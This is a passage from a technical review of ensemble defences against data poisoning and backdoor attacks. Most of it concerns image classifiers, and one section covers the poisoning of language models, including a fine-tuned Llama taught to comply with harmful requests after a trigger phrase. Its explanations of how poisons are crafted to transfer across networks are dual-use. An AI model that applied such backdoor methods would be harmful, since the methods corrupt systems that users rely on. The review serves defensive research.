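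Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images removed the backdoor for Zhao and colleagues, but here predictions still followed the box, which is a little puzzling. The boxes were in most of the training images and always agreed with the picture, whereas the white block was in a tenth of theirs and contradicted it. The architectures and fine-tuning settings also differed, so neither experiment isolates the cause.

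### A direct comparison that is hard to read

*Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) appears to be the only paper to test deep ensembles and FGE against the same backdoors. Its setting is unusual because there are several attackers at once. Each attacker supplies part of CIFAR-10 and has a separate random trigger and a randomly chosen target label. In the main comparison, the attackers together supplied 90% of the data and poisoned 40% of what they supplied, so 36% of all the images were poisoned. A trigger replaced about 40% of the pixel values in an image, which hides much more of the image than a corner patch does.

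The networks were small, with 15,722 weights, and each ensemble had as many members as there were attackers. The deep ensembles also used adversarial training. The table gives the results on triggered images, where ± is the standard deviation across attackers.

| Defence | Measure | 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack success | 39.0 ± 22.0% | 28.5 ± 21.2% | 21.0 ± 19.1% |
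| Deep ensemble | Attack success | 50.0 ± 50.0% | 20.0 ± 40.0% | 10.0 ± 30.0% |
| FGE | Attack success | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 8.0 ± 7.5% |
| None | Correct labels | 12.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Deep ensemble | Correct labels | 8.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| FGE | Correct labels | 9.0% | 10.0% | 32.0% |

Although FGE has a much lower attack success rate than the deep ensemble, both mostly give the correct label about 10% of the time, which is the same as guessing among ten classes.

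The deep ensemble's figures have a simple explanation. Suppose it gave every triggered image the same label, and exactly one of N attackers had chosen that label as the target. That attacker would succeed on 100% of images and the others on none. The average would be 100/N percent, and the standard deviation would be

100 · √( (1/N)(1 − 1/N) )

For 2, 5 and 10 attackers, this gives 50 ± 50, 20 ± 40 and 10 ± 30, exactly the reported values. FGE's zeros would follow in the same way if its constant label were one that no attacker had chosen. On this reading, each ensemble had collapsed to predicting a single label, and the gap between 50% and 0% is due to which label that was. This is inferred from the numbers, and Datta and Shadbolt do not discuss it.

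Their other comparison, which varied the trigger's density and the poison rate together from 10% to 100%, supports the same conclusion. The deep ensemble had 0% attack success and 11.1% correct labels at all five settings. A working classifier should label more images correctly when the trigger covers a tenth of the pixel values than when it covers all of them.

The exception is FGE with ten attackers, which gave the correct label 32% of the time and the attackers' labels 8% of the time. This is an improvement on the undefended network, but it is a single result from a setting in which ten triggers compete, and other defences did better on the same data. Activation clustering, which groups the network's internal responses to find and remove poisoned training images, gave 44.8% correct labels with 9.1% attack success.

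Datta and Shadbolt's own method gave the most correct labels, 62.9% with ten attackers. It trains one network per attacker on the data from all the other attackers, keeps the networks' weights close together, and then mixes those weights. When they instead started the networks from different random weights, the figure fell to 14.9%. Unlike an ordinary FGE or deep ensemble, their method requires knowing who supplied each image.

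No later study seems to have compared FGE with independently trained networks on a single, ordinary backdoor, or measured how often FGE members disagree about triggered images. The case against FGE as a defence therefore rests on Zhao and colleagues' poisoned path and on how quickly a network relearns a trigger.

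## Are poisons that fool only some networks outvoted?

Some of these poisons are outvoted. An ensemble trained on poisoned data is most likely to resist attacks that work on one network and fail on the next. Many clean-label and single-target poisons are inconsistent in this way, but the corner patch rarely is. The benefit is limited because an attack may fool almost every network for some target images and almost none for others, and because the attacker can prepare the poison against several networks at once.

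### How poison comes to depend on one network

An attacker can add a white square to an image and change its label without using a network. An attacker who has to leave the labels correct and the images almost unchanged must work out which small changes will have the wanted effect, and that depends on the victim's network. The victim hasn't trained it yet, so the attacker trains a *substitute* and fits the poison to that.

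A feature collision relies on the substitute's internal representation of the images. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stronger method, gradient matching. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, training would shift the weights in a direction that favours that label. Gradient matching makes faint changes to correctly labelled images so that training on them shifts the weights in roughly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two directions stay close enough and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also brings the target closer to the attacker's label. But they match the directions only at the substitute's weights, and a new network passes through different weights during training.

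Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that poison fitted to a single substitute network overfits to that network's weights and fails to steer newly initialised networks. According to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), feature collisions are also difficult to achieve when all the layers are training, because the network then learns a representation that separates the target from the poison.

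Even randomly cropping and mirroring images during training can weaken a poison. In tests with one substitute network, gradient matching always fooled an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet-18) trained without these changes, but succeeded only 32.5% of the time when the victim used them. Success rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while preparing the poison, so an attacker can allow for some kinds of randomness in advance.

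### New seeds and unfamiliar architectures

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* compares attacks under the same conditions, with 100 trials for most results. In one benchmark, the victim keeps the internal layers of a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a new output layer, on 2,500 images of which 25 are poisoned. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the feature collision attack, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had those layers, but only 8.5% of the time on two architectures the attacker had not used.

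In another benchmark, the victim trains a whole network from random weights on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images. The attacker has a ResNet-18, so the first column below shows results for a new seed, and the other two show results for a different architecture. MobileNetV2 is a compact network, and VGG11 is a smaller version of VGG-16.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
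| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% |

An ensemble would be fairly safe from the first five attacks, but so would a single network. Voting could make much difference only against gradient matching. Its figures are also rough. When Geiping and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark, they got 36% on MobileNetV2 instead of 25%.

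A large fall in success doesn't always mean that the poison failed to transfer. Feature collision worked 92% of the time on AlexNet, the older architecture the attacker had prepared it for, and 4% of the time on a ResNet-18. However, a separate test of ResNet-18 victims also gave 4%, so ResNet-18 may be harder to attack this way.

*Sleeper Agent* describes a backdoor that transfers much better. A small coloured patch triggers it at test time, but the poisoned training images contain only faint changes and no patch. The attack aims at one class, for example by making the network classify dogs with the patch as cats. In the main experiments, the attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrains the substitute four times on the poisoned data while preparing the attack.

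When the victim used the same architecture as the substitute but different starting weights, the attack succeeded on 85% of patched images for ResNet-18, 73% for MobileNetV2 and 75% for VGG11. Poison prepared on one ResNet-18 succeeded on only 29% of patched images when the victim was MobileNetV2 and 32% when it was VGG11. Poison prepared on VGG11 succeeded on 57% when the victim was ResNet-18.

These averages limit what voting could achieve. If the members of a deep ensemble of ResNet-18s each resist on about 15% of patched images, at least half of them can resist together on at most 30%, so the attack would still succeed at least 70% of the time. An ensemble with one network of each architecture could do better against poison prepared on a ResNet-18 alone. Any majority for the attacker would have to include MobileNetV2 or VGG11, so the attack could win on at most 61% of images and perhaps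 on as few as 23%. (Both calculations assume that the networks face the same attacks, and the paper tests neither ensemble.)

### Poison prepared against several networks

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact network can fit the poison to several substitutes at once. The gain is modest if only the random seed is unknown. *Sleeper Agent* reports that using four ResNet-18 substitutes instead of one raised the attack's success rate on a new ResNet-18 from 63% to 75% without the periodic retraining, and from 85% to 88% with it.

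The gain is larger across architectures, as the paper's other results show.

| Substitutes | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks, none with the tested architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks, including the tested architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

The table probably understates the benefit of more substitutes, because only the first row used periodic retraining. In the last row, the three networks' resistance rates add up to 79%. Two of the three must resist on the same image to stop the attack, which can happen on at most 39% of images, so the attack would win a majority on at least 61%. With a single ResNet-18 as the substitute, it could have won a majority on at most 61%.

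*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* measured a similar effect on networks with fixed internal layers, with 250 poisoned images out of 2,500. On networks other than the attacker's main one, using several architectures as substitutes raised the success rate of feature collision from 17% to 69% and that of Convex Polytope from 5% to 37%. The paper doesn't specify whether the tested architectures were among the substitutes, so some of this gain may come from preparing the poisons on the same architectures used in the test. Using several substitutes also lowered feature collision's success rate on the network the attacker knew by 14 points, to 79%.

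For gradient matching, the architectures of the attacker's substitute networks mattered more than their number. Geiping and colleagues' poisons fooled VGG11 8% of the time when crafted with one ResNet-18 and 7% when crafted with four. When they used two networks each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, while the rates on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 stayed at 49% and 38%. Mixing architectures is therefore a weaker defence if the attacker can guess which ones the defender will mix.

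In the MetaPoison experiments, Huang and colleagues needed several substitute networks even to attack new networks of a single architecture. Poison prepared with one substitute was ineffective, and success rose with more substitutes until it levelled off at around 24. The substitutes were at different stages of training, and the attacker regularly restarted them from new random weights. Keeping the same starting weights throughout reduced success from 60% to 51%.

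This kind of preparation should also help an attacker against a deep ensemble, because the ensemble's members, like the attacker's substitutes, are networks with random seeds. Poison that works on most of the substitutes is likely to work on most of the members, even though the attacker doesn't know their seeds. This is an inference, since these experiments retrained single networks. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) has the same aim but uses a different method, designing poison to survive changes in starting weights, training algorithm and architecture.

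The main obstacle for the attacker is compute. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison with 24 substitutes takes as much compute as 8,893 epochs of training. Poisoning ImageNet with it would have taken more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware, compared with less than four GPU-hours for gradient matching with one substitute. They left multiple substitutes out of their own ImageNet experiments because of the compute required. These figures date from 2020, and the attacker has to run the computation only once.

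### What a 40% average can hide

The gradient-matching attack with six substitutes succeeded in 41% of tests, averaged over the three architectures. Although this is below half, the average alone doesn't show whether a vote would usually stop the attack.

The attack fooled ResNet-18 on 49 of 100 targets, MobileNetV2 on 38 and VGG11 on 35. The published figures don't show which networks were fooled on each target, so we can't tell how often a majority vote of the three would fail. If the attack fooled all three networks on 11 targets and only one network on each of the other 89, the vote would fail on 11. If it fooled exactly two networks on each of 61 targets and none on the rest, the vote would fail on 61.

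The same uncertainty applies to networks trained from different seeds. Here q(x) is the chance that a newly trained network follows the attack on target image x. An average of 40% could mean that q(x) is 0.4 for every target, in which case a very large ensemble would stop almost every attack. It could also mean that q(x) is 1 for 40% of the targets and 0 for the others, in which case voting would change nothing.

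Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, published the kind of result needed to tell these cases apart. They used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of the first 100 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set as each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in all. For each attack, they trained eight ResNet-18s with different starting weights. The attacker knew the architecture and could alter 1% of the training images.

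The average success rate was 78.9%. If every attack had had that chance on every network, about 15% would have fooled all eight networks and about 1% would have fooled three or fewer. In fact, 58.7% fooled all eight and 17.4% fooled three or fewer. So the outcome depended heavily on the target and the chosen class, and less on the seed than the average might suggest.

Xu and colleagues did not count votes, but these figures show roughly what a vote would have done, assuming that the eight networks for each attack trained on the same poisoned images. At least 59% of the attacks would have won the vote, because they fooled all eight networks. At most 83% could have won or tied, because the rest fooled three networks or fewer. A single network was fooled 79% of the time, so voting would have lowered the attacks' success rate by at most 20 percentage points and might have raised it slightly.

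### Which targets a vote could protect

Huang and colleagues followed one CIFAR-10 bird through 72 ResNets at each of three poison rates. With no poison, every network classified the bird correctly. At 0.5%, some networks called it a dog, and at 5%, nearly all did. In a separate test with a smaller architecture and a 1% poison rate, they trained 300 networks on each of six sets of poison aimed at the same bird, and each set fooled about half of the networks. At that strength, even a large ensemble's answer would be close to a coin toss, and a small change in the amount of poison could decide it.

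Results differ for other targets. When Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack 20 aeroplane images, the success rate varied widely between aeroplanes. *Sleeper Agent* reports a similar spread for a backdoor attack, which averaged 85% success, with most trials above 95% and some much lower. A vote would do almost nothing in the trials above 95%, as with the BadNets attack that had a similar success rate.

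Xu and colleagues tried to predict which targets are easy to attack by scoring each image on how often 100 clean networks labelled it correctly, over all training epochs. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest scores and 47% on the 50 with the highest. *Poison Frogs!* also found that unusual targets are easier to attack. But the score predicts success less well away from the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with success under gradient matching was only −0.14, and on a harder dataset with 200 classes it didn't predict success consistently.

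Among other protections, Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether the members of an ensemble disagree on the most vulnerable images. If the ensemble trains on the poisoned data, this check will probably miss most attacks on those images. At a success rate of 94% per network, at most 31% of attacks would fail against one or more of five members.

Disagreement does not guarantee a correct answer either. In another MetaPoison experiment, the attacker wanted the network to give a particular bird or aeroplane any wrong label. With 10% of the training data poisoned, 20 networks misclassified the bird every time and the aeroplane 95% of the time. Their answers were spread over several wrong classes, with almost no votes for the right one. An ensemble could have flagged these images as uncertain but could not have recovered their correct labels by voting.

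No experiment has turned up that tests these attacks against a voting ensemble. Huang and colleagues describe their networks' labels as votes, but their main tally pools the results from six networks on each of ten birds, so it doesn't show how many of the birds a vote would have labelled correctly.

Geiping and colleagues accidentally came closer to testing this. They uploaded one poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its architecture and training settings, and trained five models on it. The poison was meant to make the models label a photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. Only one of the five did, so a majority vote would have stopped the attack. But "Labrador retriever" was among the top five predictions of all five models, which suggests that the poison had affected more than the one model it fooled.

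## What changes when each network sees different data?

When every member trains on the same data, a single poisoned image can influence all of them. A defender can give members different training examples, either by drawing a separate random sample for each or by dividing the data into parts that don't overlap. With random samples, every member usually still trains on some poisoned images. Dividing the data limits how many members each image can influence, which makes it possible to prove that a small attack fails, but it leaves each member with much less training data.

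### Why random samples keep the poison

*Bagging* trains each member on a random sample of the training set and takes a hard vote. In Breiman's version, the program draws as many images as the training set contains and puts each one back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular image appears at least once in N draws is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 0.63

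Each of the 500 altered images in the CIFAR-10 example would therefore appear in the training data of about 63% of the members. On average, a member would draw about 316 different altered images, or 500 counting repeats, so its poison rate would still be 1%.

Smaller samples contain fewer altered images but the same share of them. If 1% of the images are altered, each network could draw at most 68 for most networks' samples to contain none, because the chance that a sample of 68 is clean is 0.99⁶⁸, just above one half. Sixty-eight images are far too few to learn ten classes of photographs.

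The best-known use of bagging is the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that each classify an image through a series of tests on single pixels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tests a forest of 100 trees trained on 8,000 MNIST images. The corner patch succeeded on 100% of triggered images at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, while clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned forest's 94.75%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of triggered images at the 5% rate and 100% at the two higher rates. The study also tested two single linear models, and on MNIST the patch was slightly less effective against both than against the forest.

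Random labelling errors had little effect on the same forest. When the researchers gave 20% of the MNIST training images a random wrong label, the forest lost 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression, one of the linear models, lost 7.05. Random errors probably mislead different trees on different images, so the other trees can outvote the misled ones, whereas every tree learns the same wrong answer from the patch.

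At the 5% rate, 400 of the 8,000 images carried the patch, and each tree would have drawn about 253 of them. Random forests also limit each test in a tree to a random selection of pixels. With the default settings of scikit-learn, the library used in the study, each test would choose from 28 of the 784 pixels, and these would include at least one of the nine patch pixels about 28% of the time. A tree runs many tests, so it has many chances to use a patch pixel. These figures are calculated from the default settings and don't come from the study. The experiments used one fixed seed, fairly high poison rates and no neural networks, so they show that resampling can fail completely but not how often it fails.

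*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what bagging can guarantee in the worst case, where the attacker controls every member whose sample contains a poisoned example. No guarantee can hold once poisoned examples appear in the samples of more than half of the members. If the samples are as large as the training set, a single poisoned example usually appears in more than half of them.

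### How Deep Partition Aggregation limits each example

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts and trains one member on each. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, determines which part the example goes in. For images, this number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. The members then take a hard vote, and a tie goes to the class with the lowest number.

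The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the program dealt the images out in order, one extra image at the start would shift all the others and could change every member. With such a hash, inserting or removing an image changes only one part.

Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part of the data always gives the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part before training and fix each network's random seed. They use a different seed for each network, which made the ensemble slightly more accurate in most of their experiments.

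Members must not share anything else computed from the training data. Levine and Feizi adapted training code that rescaled images using averages over the whole dataset, even when a network trained on only a small part of it. A poisoned image could have affected every member through those averages, so they calculated separate averages for each part.

### The certificate

A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. For DPA, the proof takes only a few steps:

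1. Each insertion or removal changes one part of the data, so r of them change at most r parts.
2. Unchanged parts produce unchanged networks, so at most r members can vote differently.
3. In the worst case, each of those members switches from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin shrinks by two.
4. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as 2r is smaller than the margin. If 2r equals the margin, the vote is tied and the tie rule decides.

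Write n_c for the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ for the votes for another class c′. The certificate is

r = ⌊ ( n_c − max [ n_c′ + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋

The maximum is over all classes c′ other than c, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The term 1(c′ < c) is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than the winner c, and 0 otherwise, because the lower-numbered class wins a tie.

Suppose 50 members classify an image, with 40 voting for one class, 6 for another and the remaining 4 for various others. The margin is 34 votes, so half that many insertions or removals, 17, can at worst produce a tie at 23 votes each. The label is therefore certified against 17 changes if the tie rule favours the original winner, and against 16 if it favours the runner-up. The lower figure applies in the CIFAR-10 example because "airplane" wins every tie.

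Relabelling an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old example and inserts a new one. Painting a square on the image as well still counts as two. The old and new versions may belong to different parts, so one altered image can affect two members. A certificate of 17 changes covers 17 added images but only 8 altered ones.

### Why the certificate cannot cover 500 altered images

An ensemble of k members can certify against at most k/2 changes, even if all the members agree. The 500 altered images count as 1,000 changes, so a certificate against them would need at least 2,000 members voting unanimously. With 2,000 members, each would train on 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the attacker added 500 new images instead of altering existing ones, the defender would still need at least 1,000 members.

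The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest number of insertions or removals at which the ensemble still provably gives the right label for at least half the test images.

| Dataset | Members | Images per member | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
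| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, an ensemble of 3,000 members reached 93.4% accuracy, although each member was right only half the time, and the certificate covered more than 500 insertions. Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples that the vote corrects most mistakes. On CIFAR-10, adding members made the certificate smaller, because less accurate members produce smaller vote margins. With 1,000 members, the ensemble labelled fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack, so there was no median certificate.

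The best CIFAR-10 result was a median certificate of nine, which covers four altered images out of 50,000, compared with 500 in the running example. Accuracy was 70%, while ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset can exceed 93%, though with a different architecture.

These numbers describe the worst case. The proof assumes a member is compromised once a single example in its part changes, although one altered image rarely gives a network a working backdoor. If the hash spread the 500 altered images evenly over 50 members, each would train on about 10 of them and 990 clean images. The certificate would guarantee nothing in that case, and the outcome would depend on whether 10 examples are enough to teach a network the trigger.

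### What the certificate assumes about triggered images

The certificate guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives an input the same label as an ensemble trained on clean data would. If the input is a photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner, that label may not be "dog", because the square could fool the clean ensemble too. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that aggregation protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would not fool the ensemble without any poisoned training data.

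This assumption is reasonable when the trigger is a small square in the corner, but less safe when it covers much of the object or when the attacker has also designed it as an adversarial example. The published certificates also come from ordinary test images, and a trigger that hides part of the picture could reduce the margin.

A defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use the certificate. The proof holds whether it starts from the clean or the poisoned training set, so the defender can count the poisoned ensemble's votes on whatever image arrives. If the certificate for that image is 16, and the attacker made at most 16 insertions or removals, a clean ensemble would have given the same label. The defender still has to guess an upper limit on the size of the attack.

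### What splitting achieves in practice

Wang and Feizi tested DPA against attacks much larger than its certificates cover. They used all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images, in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They placed a black square, either 16 by 16 pixels or a single pixel, in the centre of randomly chosen images and changed the labels of those images to class 0. The table compares one network trained on all the data with a DPA ensemble of 16 networks.

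| Poisoned images | Average per member | Large patch, one network | Large patch, 16 members | One pixel, one network | One pixel, 16 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

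Splitting the data helped a lot against the large patch at 32 poisoned images, but hardly at all at 384, which is still only 0.03% of the training set. It nearly eliminated the single-pixel attack, which used 3,843 poisoned images. The certificate for 16 members can cover at most eight insertions or removals, so the proof guarantees none of this protection.

Splitting the data doesn't change the poison rate. If 0.3% of the whole dataset carries the trigger, about 0.3% of each part does too. Wang and Feizi therefore argue that splitting can help only if an attack gets weaker when the training set shrinks at the same poison rate, an effect they call *poisoning overfitting*. A network that sees only a few poisoned images can memorise them one by one without learning a general response to the trigger. If a network learned the trigger equally well from 2 poisoned images in 80,000 as from 32 in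 1.28 million, every member would have the backdoor and voting would not help.

The one-pixel results fit this account well. A single network barely learned the trigger from 384 examples, so it makes sense that members with about 240 each didn't learn it either. The trigger's effect in the ridge formula also depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

The large-patch result is harder to explain by the number of poisoned images alone. The attack succeeded 83.50% of the time against the ensemble with eight poisoned images per member, but 70.27% of the time against a single network with 32. One possible reason is that each member has fewer clean images to dilute the poison. Another is that class 0 could win with only a few votes. A single network trained on one sixteenth of the data labelled only 10.93% of clean images correctly, so votes unaffected by the trigger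 would often have been scattered over many of the 1,000 classes. Class 0 also won every tie, which may explain why the one-pixel attack appeared slightly more successful against the ensemble than against one network when there was very little poison. These explanations are inferences from the design, since Wang and Feizi report attack success only for whole ensembles.

To save compute, Wang and Feizi also made the members narrower than the single network. They divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of members, so each of the 16 members had layers a quarter as wide. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, but prediction took several times longer. Smaller networks can be harder to backdoor, so part of the improvement may come from their size rather than the split.

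### The loss of accuracy

The ensemble was much less accurate than the single network on ordinary images. The top label was correct for 52.53% of images with one network, 35.92% with 3 members and 18.29% with 16. The drop was smaller when the correct class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, from 97.03% with one network to 83.17% with 16 members.

In the one-pixel attack with 3,843 poisoned images, the single network gave the attacker's label to 80.89% of triggered images, so it could have labelled at most about 19% of them correctly. The ensemble resisted the attack almost every time, but it labelled only 18% of ordinary images correctly. It may therefore have labelled few, if any, more triggered images correctly than the single network did. Wang and Feizi don't report how many triggered images the ensemble labelled correctly.

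A defender can choose how many members to use by training one network on a small fraction of the data and measuring its accuracy. Voting raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points over a single network trained on the same fraction, so an ensemble is unlikely to be accurate unless its members already are. If a task needs about n examples to reach the desired accuracy and the dataset has N, the defender can use roughly N/n members.

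*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits any defence: if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The paper shows that, if the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its members use the most data-efficient training method. Under the conjecture, a dataset of 50,000 examples for a task that needs 1,000 could tolerate roughly 50 poisoned ones, a tenth of the number in the running example.

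Levine and Feizi show that better training methods can greatly improve accuracy when the attacker can change labels but not images. Every member can then safely learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, this ensemble reached 89.02% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for ordinary DPA of the same size, and its median certificate covered 392 changed labels. But a backdoor attacker also alters images, and the altered images would reach every member through the shared training stage, so this certificate doesn't apply to the white-square backdoor.

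### Splitting a language model's training data

Language models train on far more data than image classifiers, so splitting the data might be more practical for them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, gives some idea of what splitting could achieve. At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not enough. The researchers normally trained each model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for two of the sizes made little difference.

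If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, splitting the corpus helps the defender. Three members would each get about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. The attacker could respond by writing more documents. The table shows the calculation for a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the amount used to train the largest model.

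| Members | Poisoned documents per member, if the attacker adds 250 | Documents needed for 250 per member | Their share of all tokens | Model size suited to each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 0.00016% | 13 billion parameters |
| 3 | 83 | 750 | 0.0005% | 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.0016% | 1.3 billion |
| 50 | 5 | 12,500 | 0.008% | 260 million |

These figures are calculated from the study's averages, and the researchers did not train an ensemble. The number of documents the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of members, while each member shrinks by the same factor. With 50 members, the attacker would still need less than 0.01% of the corpus, and the defender would have 50 very small models instead of one large one. Splitting could stop an attacker who can place only a few hundred documents, but probably not one who can publish thousands of web pages.

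The attacker may not need 250 documents in every part either, because poisoning a majority of the members is enough. An attacker who could predict the hash could poison two of three members with 500 documents. Wang and Feizi make this harder by giving the hash random weights, so an attacker can't easily work out where an image will go. The DPA certificate holds even if the attacker knows this, because it assumes the worst possible placement.

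The study also suggests why splitting the data could work. When each training batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. An ensemble member with fewer poisoned documents would get fewer such steps, unless it went through its part of the data several times.

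In the caption-matching experiments of *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 75 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor as long as the dataset held fewer than about a million examples. Suppose a defender divides 3 million examples, 300 of them poisoned, among four ensemble members. Each member would get 750,000 examples, about 75 of them poisoned, so all four would probably learn the backdoor. Splitting the data helps only if each member gets fewer poisoned examples than the attack needs, and a defender usually doesn't know that number.

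The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success. A defender could also split the fine-tuning data among the ensemble's members, but if they all started from the same pre-trained model, they would share any backdoor it already had.

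The result covers only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages. Voting is also harder for chatbots than for classifiers, because two unpoisoned models will rarely write the same paragraph, although members can still vote on whether to refuse a request.

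### Certificates that allow some overlap

Strict splitting gives each example to one member. Several later methods let members share examples in a controlled way, to give each member more training data or to enlarge the certificate. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several members in a fixed pattern, which produces stronger certificates than DPA.

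Chen and colleagues' version, *hash bagging*, uses several hash functions. Each function divides the whole dataset into parts, with one member trained on each part. For example, five hash functions that each divide CIFAR-10 into ten parts would give 50 members, each trained on 5,000 images. An added image would reach exactly five members, one for each hash function. If the members were trained on random samples of the same size instead, an added image would reach about five members on average, but some images would reach many more, and a worst-case attacker would poison those.

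Levine and Feizi's certificates allow the attacker to choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image, but a real attacker poisons the data once and has to use the same examples against every image. Chen and colleagues therefore also compute the largest number of test predictions that a single set of poisoned examples could change at once. The exact calculation is too slow for large test sets, so they divide the test set into groups and add up the worst case for each group, which gives a weaker but still valid guarantee. Counting changed predictions across the whole test set is a more natural measure for backdoors, which are meant to work on many images.

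### Certificates that include the trigger

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) addresses the assumption that the trigger alone would not fool a clean ensemble. Its certificate has four limits: how many training examples the attacker changes, how far each image moves, how far each label moves, and how much the attacker changes the test image by adding the trigger.

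Their defence draws a random sample of the training data, adds random noise to the images and labels, trains a network on the result, and adds noise to the test image too. It repeats this many times and averages the predictions. The noise makes the poisoned and clean versions of the data harder to tell apart. An *f-divergence* is a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

D_f( Q ‖ P ) = average over P of f( Q/P )

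Here P describes the noisy data that the defence produces without the attack, Q describes the noisy data with it, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. Rose and Oprea calculate the largest divergence that an attack within the four limits can cause, then look for the worst class probabilities that this divergence allows. If the original class still has the highest probability, they certify the prediction.

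One advantage of the method is that a defender can combine different kinds of sampling and noise without a new proof for each combination. Several earlier certificates are special cases of it. However, it covers only changes to existing examples, while DPA covers adding and removing images.

The certificate also depends on how the defender measures the size of a trigger. Changing a 3 by 3 square from black to white in all three colour channels moves an image by √27, or about 5.2, in Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. To cover this trigger, the limit on changes to the test image would have to be at least that large. The framework also allows a distance that counts changed pixels, which may suit a small patch better.

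### Sending suspicious examples to one member

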